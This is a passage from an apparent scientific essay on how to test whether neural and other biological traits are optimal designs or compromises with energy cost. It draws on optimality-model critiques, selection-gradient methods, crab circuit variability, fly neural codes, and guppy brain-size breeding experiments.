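Laughlin's fly neurons followed the response curve that natural scenes implied, and mouse receptive fields changed across the retina in the directions that Gupta and colleagues predicted. A match like this supports an optimality model only if other explanations would have made it less likely. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes a proposal by Baum and Donoghue that makes this idea exact. They measure the evidence for an adaptation by a ratio:

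$$\frac{P(\text{trait evolves} \mid \text{selection for the proposed role})}{P(\text{trait evolves} \mid \text{no such selection})}$$

If a trait is equally likely under two explanations, such as "compromise" and "functional optimum", it is not evidence for one over the other, however closely it matches the model.

### A test for a single trait

In their 1994 paper, Orzack and Sober separated three claims that biologists often conflate: that selection played some role in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it is a sufficient explanation of the trait and the trait is locally optimal. A locally optimal trait is better than the alternatives open to an otherwise similar organism. An elephant's legs can therefore be locally optimal even though no elephant escapes predators by flying.

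To test the strongest claim, a researcher builds what Orzack and Sober call a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. If adding those factors would not significantly improve the model's predictions, selection is a sufficient explanation.

The model has to fit quantitatively. Predicting that a wasp will have more daughters than sons, for example, is not enough, because selection could push a trait in the right direction without bringing it to the best value. Judging the fit by eye is unreliable. One book said that data on wasp sex ratios met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

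The model also has to fit every individual equally well. Suppose a model predicts a release probability of 0.3 at some synapse, but half the rats in a population have a value of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. The average is exactly 0.3, but no rat has that value. Researchers need repeated measurements of each animal to separate real differences between animals from measurement error. Real differences do not always rule out optimality, since selection may have acted on a combination of traits. In that case the model should predict the combination, and each animal should fit the prediction.

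Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements, one of them on digger wasps. In her six-week life, a female chooses about a dozen times between digging a nest and entering one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of choices matched the model's prediction, and the females did not differ significantly from one another. The same model failed in Michigan. Orzack and Sober warn that too few measurements can make individuals look alike, and a dozen choices per female is not many.

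The other set was on a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*. Researchers measured the sex ratios that females of 12 strains produced in three situations. For most strains the models predicted the direction of the trends but not the actual ratios, and some strains fitted much better than others. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important but that the evidence did not support optimality.

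They hoped that 40 or 50 such studies, perhaps within ten years, would show whether most traits are locally optimal. Twenty-eight years later, Zhang (2022) reported in *Empirical adaptationism revisited* that nobody had carried out the project.

A trait that passes the test may still be a compromise, because the censored model leaves out genetic obstacles but keeps the background limits on the organism. For a neuron, those limits could include its energy supply.

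### Objections to the test

Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that Orzack and Sober's test favours adaptationism, because a model with only selection passes if it fits the data, even though a model with only drift might fit just as well. Orzack and Sober say that researchers need more data when competing explanations work equally well, but Godfrey-Smith points out that their main statement of the test omits this requirement.

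Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing models of similar complexity. In a study of ion channels, an energy model with three adjustable numbers could be compared with a model of cell growth that also has three. This is fairer than comparing a simple model with a more detailed version of itself, because extra detail usually improves the fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the detailed model may also be fitting noise. Godfrey-Smith would also compare species to see whether animals with similar ways of life resemble each other more than close relatives do.

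Brandon and Rausher also asked how far back in time a model should start. Suppose that drift eliminates the best of three variants while it is still rare, and selection then spreads the second best. A model that starts after the loss can explain the outcome by selection alone, while one that starts earlier has to include drift. Brandon and Rausher would start when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang accepts this for a single trait but argues that it makes results hard to tally across traits. A model of how laboratory bacteria came to feed on citrate would cover less than two decades, while a model of how the coelacanth's vision adapted to the narrow band of blue light in deep water would cover about 200 million years. Counting each as one success would treat them as equally informative. Zhang adds that biologists have no complete list of traits from which to draw a fair sample.

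These problems are less serious for a verdict on one neural parameter than for a verdict on evolution in general. Neuroscientists also may not need to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues that biologists seldom use an optimality model to claim this, and more often claim only that the model accurately represents the part selection played. Requiring the model to fit individuals is still useful for that weaker claim. At the rat relay synapse, for example, averaging over all the cells would have hidden those in which the natural conductance was not the most efficient.

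### A cost that nobody listed

A modeller can often rescue a failed prediction by adding a cost. In the general formula, the best value is where B′(θ) = λC′(θ). If both benefit and cost are still rising at the measured value, the modeller can choose

$$\lambda = \frac{B'(\theta_{\text{measured}})}{C'(\theta_{\text{measured}})}$$

and, provided that the benefit rises ever more slowly and the cost does not, the measured value becomes the best one. A single value below the benefit's peak therefore can't test a model whose cost weight is free.

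The synapse model of Malkin and colleagues, in which the best odds of release are proportional to λ^(−2/3), shows how easy this is. Suppose a modeller expects a release probability of 0.5 but measures 0.2. The measured odds are 0.25 instead of 1, so making λ eight times as large removes the discrepancy. The modeller could justify the increase by proposing that the model omits some harm that grows in proportion to energy use, such as wear on the machinery that recycles the packets of transmitter.

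The same change has a second, testable consequence. The best number of packets is proportional to λ^(−1/6), so an eightfold increase in λ should reduce it by about 29 per cent. If two synapses produce the same average response but have release probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the one with the lower probability should also have 29 per cent fewer packets ready. Adjusting one number can always make the model fit one measurement, but the model will fit both only if it is at least roughly right.

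Orzack and Sober ask for independent grounds for any constraint that a modeller adds after the original model fails to fit. They also expect the revised model to fit all individuals equally well. To test for the proposed wear on the recycling machinery, a researcher could measure how quickly the machinery fails at different rates of release, without using the release probability that the wear was meant to explain.

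### Rival objectives and flat peaks

Two objectives can lead to the same design. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to an edge at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field derived receptive fields like those of these cells from photographs of nature by looking for a code in which only a few cells are active at a time. In 2003 Jarmo Hurri and Aapo Hyvärinen derived similar ones from natural video by looking for cells whose level of activity stays steady from moment to moment. These receptive fields fit both objectives, but the objectives could have different implications for an emulation. Keeping few cells active may be valuable partly because it saves energy, whereas a steady signal could be useful regardless of how much energy is available.

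The firing-rate model has the same problem, since one low rate can be the best under three different objectives. To choose between objectives, researchers have to find a condition in which the objectives lead to different predictions. For the visual cells, they might test how responses change when an animal grows up seeing images that flicker at random, which give a cell little steady structure to learn.

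A flat peak creates a different difficulty, because small departures from the best value hardly affect performance. Near the top of a smooth curve, the loss grows roughly as the square of the distance from that value. If a spike uses ten times as much energy as silence, the most efficient firing probability is 0.165, but any probability from 0.1 to 0.25 gives at least about 95 per cent of the maximum bits per unit of energy. One neuron could therefore fire two and a half times as often as another and be almost as efficient.

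A neuron can perform almost perfectly even if its firing probability is not very close to the best value. Even a neuron that fires half the time, three times as often as the optimum in this model, reaches 70 per cent of the maximum efficiency. A report that a cell reaches 70 per cent of the optimum would therefore be weak evidence for the model unless arbitrary values did much worse. But a firing probability of 0.11 would not be good evidence against the model either, because selection may barely favour 0.165 over it. A claim of fit is easier to judge when it includes the range of values that would have performed about as well.

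### Maximising the wrong thing

Most neural models described so far measure benefit in bits, on the assumption that an animal with more information does better. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2018), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, tested this assumption with a model of a creature looking for food on a ring. At each step, the food source stays put or moves one place left or right at random. The creature can jump to any place on the ring, and it knows everything about its world except where the source is. In the simpler version of the model, it learns how far away the source is but not in which direction.

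The team compared a creature that always moved to reduce its uncertainty about the food source's location as much as possible, one that moved to the source's most probable location, and one that combined the two strategies. The first creature always had the most information on average, but the best place to learn where the food is need not have much food, and this creature gathered the most only when the source moved most unpredictably. The combined strategy did best when the source was most predictable, and moving to the most probable location did best at intermediate levels of predictability.

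The model put no penalty on energy use or computation, so hidden penalties did not cause the mismatch. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that information and usefulness have no simple relationship. One artificial world can't show how often the two diverge in nature, but it refutes the claim that the best behaviour is always the best at gathering information.

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark objects moving through the visual field but hardly respond when the lights get brighter or dimmer. For an animal that eats flies, the few bits such a cell sends may be worth more than the rest of the information about the scene. The cell would still score as wasteful on a measure that values all bits equally, because it ignores most of the scene. Changing this cell in an emulated frog so that it transmits more of the image could make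 the frog worse at catching food.

### Are Bayesian models just-so stories?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a similar argument about models of perception and reasoning. Bayesian models calculate the best conclusion to draw from uncertain evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E the evidence, Bayes's theorem gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To turn the result into a decision, the modeller also needs a utility function, which sets the value of each outcome.

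*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) illustrates Bayes' theorem with a blood test that detects 99.5 per cent of lung cancers and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy people. If the prior probability of cancer is 0.5 per cent, a positive result raises it to 33 per cent. If the prior is one in three, the same result raises it to 98 per cent. Two people with suitably different priors could therefore give very different answers and both be reasoning perfectly.

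Bowers and Davis argue that modellers adjust the prior, the likelihood or the utility function after seeing the data, which lets them make almost any behaviour look close to optimal. Modellers also seldom compare their predictions with those of simpler rules, although any rule that works reasonably well will predict much the same behaviour. Bowers and Davis consider the evidence from neuroscience even weaker. Mathematicians have shown how groups of neurons could carry out Bayesian calculations, but Bowers and Davis see little or no evidence that neurons do.

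Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bayesian modellers use the optimal solution to explain why people behave as they do, and rarely try to prove that people are optimal. Griffiths and colleagues accept that the general Bayesian approach can't be falsified, but say that this is true of every theoretical framework and that particular models can fail. They add that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, which are often harder to see. They cite one study that compared Bayesian models with seven alternatives, and another that measured how often events of different sizes occur and used those frequencies as priors. They also cite recordings of neurons that combine signals from different senses in a way that reflects how reliable each signal is.

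In a further reply, Bowers and Davis said that in practice people treat a successful Bayesian model both as an explanation and as evidence for optimality. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers can make such models look better than they are by choosing which tasks to report and which version of the model to use for each task.

Bowers and Davis are right that a good fit is nearly worthless as evidence of optimality if the prior was chosen to fit the behaviour. Their objection does not apply to a prior measured beforehand. Similarly, a cost weight in an optimality model is informative only if its value comes from something other than the trait the model is meant to explain.

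Griffiths and colleagues also concede that a correct account of what a system is for may fit the data less well than a correct account of its mechanism, because it leaves out the deviations that the mechanism causes. Someone explaining behaviour in general terms can tolerate those deviations, but someone looking for compromises in neural parameters needs to study them.

*Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), by Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison, reviewed eight classes of suboptimal decision from laboratory tasks. For example, people set poor thresholds for reporting that they saw something, gave up too much accuracy for speed or too much speed for accuracy, and gave the wrong weight to one sense when combining it with another. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models of the observer and test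 them on many tasks.

Collecting failures helps correct for selective reporting of successes. But a poor decision in a laboratory might come from a rule that works well where the person learned it. A person's decisions are also only indirect evidence about the parameters of any one neuron. A badly placed threshold shows that something limits performance, but we need a model of the mechanism to tell whether the limit is energy, learning or noise.

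### Reading trade-offs from the shape of the data

In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, Shoval and colleagues (2012) proposed a way to detect a trade-off without having to guess the objective and the drawbacks. They plot each animal or species as a point whose coordinates are its traits. For each task that affects survival, one point on the plot, called the archetype, performs best, and performance falls with distance from it.

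Suppose there are two tasks, with archetypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A cell at (4, 3) is 5 units from one archetype and about 6.7 from the other. If it moves to (4, 0), the distances shrink to 4 and 6, so it gets better at both tasks. The same is true of any point off the line between the archetypes, so selection should bring every cell to the line. Where a cell ends up on the line depends on how important each task is for that cell. Three tasks give a filled triangle, and four give a tetrahedron.

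A researcher can then infer the tasks from the data. If the data form a triangle, there are probably three tasks, and the animals nearest each corner may reveal what they are. Shoval and colleagues found a triangle in measurements of Darwin's finches, and its corners seemed to correspond to different diets. For neurons, a corner occupied by cells that use very little energy might indicate that saving energy is one of the tasks. The traits of cells away from that corner might then be compromises with the need to save energy, because without that need their best values should shift towards the other corners.

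ParTI is a program that looks for these shapes and tests whether they are statistically significant. In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021), Mengyi Sun and Jianzhi Zhang ran it on real and simulated data in which no optimisation had taken place, and it very often reported a significant shape anyway.

Sun and Zhang traced the errors to two causes. One is shared ancestry. Three groups of relatives that each resemble their own ancestor form three clusters, which can look like the corners of a triangle. The other is that ParTI lets users make many choices in the analysis, so someone who tries enough combinations will probably find a significant result. Sun and Zhang concluded that their findings cast doubt on almost all results from the program.

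Neurons within one brain could produce the same illusion. Cells of one type resemble each other because they develop in similar ways, so three cell types could form a triangle without any trade-off between tasks. The geometric argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but many other processes also produce triangles. A triangle is therefore weak evidence for trade-offs unless someone has independently measured how well the cells at each corner perform their proposed task.

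### Evidence about one parameter

The conductance of the rat relay synapse looks like a compromise between information and energy use, but nobody has shown that the extra information from a larger conductance would be useful to the rat. The table lists measurements that would help decide whether it is a compromise, assuming that selection has had time to act and that suitable variants existed.

| Measurement | Compromise with energy | Functional optimum with respect to energy |
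|---|---|---|
| The rat's performance on natural visual tasks when the conductance is larger | Improves | Stays the same or gets worse |
| The conductance of synapses that do the same job but need more energy for the same current | Smaller | The same |
| The best conductance in the model when the cost weight is zero | Larger than the natural one | The natural one |

The first measurement is the most important because it replaces bits with a measure closer to what benefits the animal. If a larger conductance made a rat no better at detecting a moving shape, avoiding obstacles or any other task that depends on the synapse, the natural conductance could be a functional optimum even though the larger one transmits more bits.

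The cost weight could come from a different synapse. If two synapses draw on the same energy budget and a bit is worth the same at both, selection should bring them to the point where a little more energy buys the same benefit at each:

$$\frac{B_1'}{C_1'} = \frac{B_2'}{C_2'} = \lambda$$

A researcher could estimate λ at one synapse and use it to predict the conductance of the other with no free parameters. A correct prediction would be much stronger evidence than a fit at either synapse alone, but a wrong one would be harder to interpret because a bit of information may not be equally valuable at both synapses.

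Another possible result is that rats see better with a larger conductance, while synapses with very different energy demands all have the same conductance. The natural value would then be below the functional optimum, but energy would be an unlikely reason. The next step would be to examine whether development can produce a stronger synapse at all.

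## What can differences between individuals of one species show?

Animals of one species have almost the same anatomy, way of life and ancestry, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that confound comparisons between species. If wild rats differ in the conductance of their relay synapses, a researcher could in principle test whether rats with a typical conductance leave more offspring than rats with a high or low one. Biologists have a standard method for such questions, but have mostly used it on traits that are easier to measure, such as body size.

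### Measuring selection

Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced the method in 1983 in *The measurement of selection on correlated characters*. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, they offered it partly as an answer to Gould and Lewontin, since biologists who measured selection would not have to invent stories about it. For a single trait, the researcher fits this curve to data on many individuals:

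$$w = \alpha + \beta z + \frac{\gamma}{2} z^2$$

Here w is relative fitness, meaning an individual's survival or number of offspring divided by the population's average. The trait z is usually measured in standard deviations from the mean, and α is a constant. The selection gradient β is the slope of the curve at the mean, and γ is its curvature.

A clear slope suggests that the average animal is not at the peak of fitness. If γ is negative, the curve bends downwards and peaks at z = −β/γ. With β = 0.1 and γ = −0.2, the peak is half a standard deviation above the mean, and animals on both sides of it do worse, which is stabilising selection. If γ is −0.02 instead, the calculated peak is five standard deviations above the mean, where there are no animals, so the data show only a slope that flattens a little.

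One of Lande and Arnold's examples used house sparrows that Hermon Bumpus had collected after a winter storm, some dead and some alive. The gradients for traits related to size ranged from −0.27 to −0.52, so a bird one standard deviation larger than average had roughly a quarter to a half less relative fitness. Most selection is weaker. Svensson reports an average strength of 0.16 across thousands of estimates, and perhaps only 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. Detecting gradients this small takes at least several hundred animals. Measuring an ion channel often means dissecting the animal, so researchers can't count the offspring it would have had.

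A slope can also persist without moving the population. The change in the average from one generation to the next is

$$R = h^2 S$$

where S is the difference that selection makes to the average within a generation and h² is the share of the trait's variation that offspring inherit in a predictable way. If animals differ in a synapse's strength only because of what they have learned, h² is zero. Selection could then favour stronger synapses in every generation without making them any stronger.

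When researchers measure several traits, they add a term to the regression of fitness for each trait and each pair of traits. This separates selection on one trait from selection on another that varies with it, but only if they have measured both. For example, males in good condition might grow long tails and also win mates for some other reason. To rule this out in the long-tailed widowbird, Malte Andersson shortened and lengthened males' tails by cutting and gluing feathers, and males with longer tails got more matings. Without a similar experiment, a link between channel density and fitness might only show that well-fed animals have more channels and more offspring.

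### Why a peak does not identify the cost

Suppose the regression shows that fitness peaks at the average value of a neural parameter. The slope at the mean, which is β = B′ − λC′ in the general formula, is then zero. This happens at a functional optimum, where B′ and C′ are both zero, and at a compromise, where λC′ equals B′, so the regression gives the same result in either case.

To tell a compromise from a best design, a researcher has to find or create conditions in which the constraint differs. If the best value of a trait is higher where food is plentiful, the usual value is probably a compromise with limited energy. Svensson gives a hypothetical example in which predation by birds favours small voles and crowding favours large ones. An intermediate size could be a compromise between the two pressures, but a biologist who studied voles in only one place could not tell which pressures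 had produced it.

A peak can appear even when the trait has no effect on fitness. An animal with many harmful mutations may have unusual values for many traits and also leave few offspring for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. McGuigan and colleagues (2011) explain that widespread pleiotropy can make a trait appear to be under stabilising selection in this way. An extreme firing rate, for example, might be a sign of poor health without causing any harm itself.

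Alan Grafen raised a broader objection in 1988. He argued that the regression detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know what a trait is for and would learn more by altering it. For example, they should study the spots on a butterfly's wing by adding or removing spots. Svensson replies that if the average value is the best one, selection must now be acting against other values, and the regression can detect that. This is right in principle, but detection becomes harder as selection brings animals closer to the peak. Once nearly all are close to it, they differ too little for anyone to measure its curvature, and an experiment that creates more extreme values is more informative.

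### Wide and narrow variation

Physiologists often know how much a parameter varies between animals but not how the variation affects fitness. A parameter may vary widely because it does not matter, or because the best value differs between places or years. Mutation could also be adding variation as fast as selection removes it, especially if many genes affect the trait. Or each animal's other parameters could compensate, so that its value suits the rest of its nervous system.

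The last possibility matters most to anyone who wants to change a parameter. Suppose a neuron works well only when two channel densities, a and b, match, so that

$$w = 1 - c\,(a-b)^2$$

If the densities a and b rise and fall together across animals, fitness will hardly vary with a, so a regression on a alone will give a slope and curvature near zero. But raising only a by one unit in a neuron whose densities match reduces fitness by c. A regression that included both densities and their product could detect this effect if some of the animals had mismatched densities.

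Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, argue that we should expect wide variation even in a nearly optimal system. Near a peak, performance falls roughly as the square of the distance from it, so a combination of parameters with a hundredth of the curvature of another can shift ten times as far for the same loss. The team calculated these curvatures for a model of a small circuit in the crab, whose 20 parameters were the numbers of each kind of ion channel. Some combinations could vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the circuit's rhythm.

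This weakens the argument that variable parameters can't be close to optimal, but changing a parameter alone may impair performance even if it can vary along with others. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about a gene network in the fly embryo. Many of its parameters can vary, but removing a gene impairs performance even after all the others readjust.

Narrow variation in a trait between individuals is also ambiguous. Selection may be eliminating other values, but development may instead produce few variants, or a feedback process in the cell may hold the value steady. Even if selection is responsible, the value could be either a compromise or the best value for the trait's function, since fitness would peak at that value in either case.

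Narrow variation is more informative when there is an independent reason for it. Bauer and colleagues explain why an insect's eye has a regular lattice of receptors, although a human retina works well with scattered ones. In an insect, the distance between receptors is also the width of the lens, so irregular spacing would make many lenses wider or narrower than is best.

### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

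Much of the evidence on compensation comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach movements of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts of spikes in turn. Researchers can identify the same neurons in every animal, so they can compare them between individuals.

In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in one of the ganglion's neurons in 22 crabs. Each conductance varied three- to fourfold between animals. The team then built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike per burst. A model with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

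The table shows the average model and three of the one-spike neurons, which differ only in the two conductances listed. The potassium conductance helps end each spike.

| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

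To fire a second spike, the neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start that spike and enough potassium conductance to reset the membrane after the first. A neuron in which either conductance is low fires only once. The one-spike neurons therefore form an L on a chart of the two conductances, and their average lies outside the L.

Raising the sodium conductance from 50 to 400 turns the second neuron into the first, which still fires one spike. The same change in the third neuron would leave both conductances high, and it would probably fire extra spikes. Whether a neuron still fires one spike after the change therefore depends on another parameter of the same cell. The result also suggests that filling gaps in an emulation's data with population averages is risky, although averaging did work for the model neurons that fired several spikes per burst.

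Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) extended the idea to a whole circuit in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. Their model had three neurons, each with five or six versions, and seven synapses, each with five or six strengths from zero to very strong. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations and compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, every feature was within the range recorded in the lobsters.

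Among these successful circuits, six of the seven synapses took every tested strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits, although the strengths tested went up to 100. That synapse is also weak in real animals. Most synapses still varied over the entire range when Prinz and colleagues selected only circuits within 10 per cent of a chosen rhythm on all 15 features, so the variety was not explained by accepting the full range of rhythms found in lobsters.

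Nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed, so those six synapses cannot be set at will. Each strength works in some circuits, but only when the other parameters have suitable values.

The model circuits may also exaggerate how much real ones vary. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show how animals build their circuits. Prinz and colleagues themselves note that real circuits must keep working when hormones and other modulators change their neurons, which could rule out many of the combinations. Channel densities in real neurons tend to rise and fall together, and *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* (2025) suggests neurons may use only part of the range that would work.

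Recordings from living circuits confirm that synapses vary, but suggest that compensation is less simple. Goaillard and colleagues (2009) found that the period of the rhythm ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds in 69 crabs, while each neuron started and stopped firing at about the same point in the cycle. The LP neuron fires when inhibition from two sources wears off. In 22 crabs, the standard deviation was 32 per cent of the mean for one input and 41 per cent for the other, but only 19 per cent for their sum. Crabs with a strong input from one source tended to have a weak input from the other. Some of this pattern could be an artefact, because the team measured the two inputs together and then calculated each one's share. An error in that calculation would make one input look too strong and the other too weak.

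The stronger the input from the PD neurons, the later in the cycle LP began to fire (a correlation of 0.77). In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features of the input that vary with LP's timing also control it. They blocked most of LP's natural input and injected artificial currents of 80 different shapes. LP's timing depended most on the features that varied least between crabs, while the features that correlated with its timing across crabs had little effect.

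Anwar and colleagues also found no linear correlation between the synaptic input and LP's own ion channels, which is evidence against one simple form of compensation. They conclude that timing is similar across crabs because the animals tightly control the few features that determine it. All the artificial currents had the same peak strength, so the conclusion applies more to the input's shape and timing than to its overall strength. For those features, narrow variation was a better guide to a feature's importance than correlation with the output.

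Two circuits with the same rhythm may also respond differently to the same change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that disturbing apparently identical circuits can reveal differences between them. A modification that was harmless in one emulated crab could therefore fail in another.

Changing one parameter in a living cell can also change others. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* (2025) describes adding a bacterial sodium channel to neurons that fruit flies use to learn about smells. The neurons reduced their own sodium channels and became harder to excite, although extra sodium channels should make a neuron easier to excite. The flies also learned less well. An emulation with this regulation of sodium channels would respond differently to an added channel than one without it.

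### One neuron in 24 flies

Researchers can also compare what the same neuron signals in different animals. The H1 neuron of a fly responds to horizontal motion across a wide area and helps the fly keep a steady course. Kfir, Renan and colleagues (2012), in *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code*, recorded H1 in 18 flesh flies and six blow flies while the flies watched a 40-second film of moving bars 256 times.

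The team divided each recording into intervals of 2 milliseconds, marked each as a spike or a silence, and treated eight intervals in a row as a word. For each moment of the film, they worked out how often a fly produced each word. If P and Q are the resulting probabilities for two flies and M is the average of P and Q, the difference between the flies is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum P\log_2\frac{P}{M} + \frac{1}{2}\sum Q\log_2\frac{Q}{M}$$

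D is the average information that one word gives about which of the two flies produced it. It is zero if the flies respond identically and one bit if a single word always identifies the fly.

The codes differed by 14.0 bits per second between flesh flies and by 20.7 between flesh flies and blow flies, or about 0.22 and 0.33 bits per 16-millisecond word. The difference between two flesh flies was about two thirds as large as the difference between families, so one fly's code would poorly predict the exact code of its relatives. But the flesh flies included at least two species, and the team could not identify the females to species, so some of the 14.0 bits may reflect differences between species.

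Kfir and colleagues kept some of the flesh flies behind a white curtain that let in light but hid the surroundings. The codes differed no more between these flies and flies with a natural view than they did among flies kept together. The team suggests that genes control the variation, although the flies had spent as little as five days in these conditions.

None of this shows whether the variation matters. D measures how easily an observer can tell two flies apart, and two codes can be easy to tell apart yet equally useful for steering. The comparison of families measures something closer to the benefit and cost in an optimality model. Blow flies used about 45 per cent more spikes than flesh flies and transmitted about 20 per cent more information, so they transmitted roughly 17 per cent less per spike. If a spike takes the same energy in both families, the flesh fly's code is more efficient.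 As with the fly photoreceptors, the difference could reflect a compromise with energy, or some flies could need less information. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure how well the flies steer.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

Some large studies of humans have measured both a brain trait and performance. *Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations* (Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants. Most reasonable methods of analysis gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s between brain volume and intelligence test scores. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study, after adjusting for factors such as height and social background. With a correlation of 0.2, people whose brains are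 one standard deviation larger than average score about three IQ points above the mean, on average, and brain volume accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in scores.

Richer families might have children with both larger brains and higher intelligence test scores, so comparing siblings is a better test of cause and effect. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.18 between brain size and intelligence within families, after correcting for measurement error, in a sample of 1,022 people. At that correlation, the sibling with the larger brain would have the higher ability in about 56 per cent of pairs. But an illness or harmful mutations in one sibling may still have reduced both brain volume and test performance.

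Even if a larger brain does raise scores slightly, the correlation is evidence only about the benefit. It suggests that average brain volume is below the value that would give the highest scores, but the reason could be the energy a brain uses, the difficulty of giving birth to a large-headed baby or the time a brain takes to grow. The abilities these tests measure may also have added little to the number of children people had. Comparing siblings does not show which explanation is right, because it also omits the disadvantages of a larger brain.

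The extra energy a larger brain needs is easy to estimate. If energy use rises in proportion to volume, a brain 10 per cent larger than one that runs on 20 watts needs 2 more watts, or about 40 kilocalories a day. The cost weight λ is still missing. It depends on how many fewer children ancestors who often went hungry would have had if they had needed those 40 kilocalories, which can't be estimated from the test scores of well-fed volunteers.

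## What happens when experimenters change the selection or the energy supply?

Researchers can run experiments on animals that they cannot run on people. They can change the trait, for instance by breeding for larger brains, and record what the animals gain and lose. They can also change the supposed constraint, for instance by cutting the food supply, and see whether the trait changes.

Changing the selection or the energy supply gives stronger evidence than correlations do because the experimenter decides which animals get the change. Wild fish with large brains might live in streams with more food, which would also affect how fast they grow and how many young they have. Experimenters can rule out such differences by keeping fish bred for large or small brains in identical tanks.

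The general formula gives a prediction for experiments that change the energy supply. At the best value, B′(θ*) = λC′(θ*). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\lambda} = \frac{C'(\theta^*)}{B''(\theta^*) - \lambda\, C''(\theta^*)}$$

The denominator is negative at a peak, so if a higher value of the trait uses more energy, the best value falls when energy becomes scarcer and λ rises. A trait that is a compromise with energy should therefore change when the food supply changes, as long as the animal can adjust it.

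### Guppies bred for brain size

The best-known experiment that changed the trait used guppies. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, summarise the results and defend them against critics. They could weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes the procedure. The team started with three separate populations of 75 pairs and calculated how far each parent's brain weight was above or below the usual weight for its body length. They added the two parents' figures, then bred from the offspring of the pairs in the top and bottom quarters.

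The selection experiment produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines of fish. Chance could give one small population unusual brains, but it would be unlikely to push all six lines in the intended directions. After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the two groups. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, infer from the speed of the change that selection acted on genetic variants already present in the population, since new mutations would have taken longer.

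In the learning test, each female found food next to a card with a particular number of symbols, either two or four. The team then put up both cards without food and noted which one she swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones (p = 0.006).

Fish from the large-brained lines had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler had proposed in 1995 that the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, might shrink as a larger brain evolves. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and they did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

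Both the benefit and the cost were greater in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines, as they would be if brain size were a compromise. But the learning test compared these lines only with each other, not with ordinary guppies. Chen and colleagues found that after three generations, large-brained males had brains 3.9 per cent heavier than males of the original population, while small-brained males had brains 8.1 per cent lighter. For females, the figures were 4.0 per cent heavier and 2.8 per cent lighter. Some of the difference in learning could therefore come from the harm done by shrinking the brain, in which case a larger brain than usual might add little.

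### Did the large-brained fish learn better?

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so never had the chance to connect the card with food. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, preferred four symbols from the start, or found the symbols easier to see.

Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the sessions, so all of them must have eaten during training. To check for differences in appetite, they offered 24 females an unfamiliar pellet once a day for a week and found no significant difference in how often the two groups ate it. With so few fish, though, they could have missed a modest difference.

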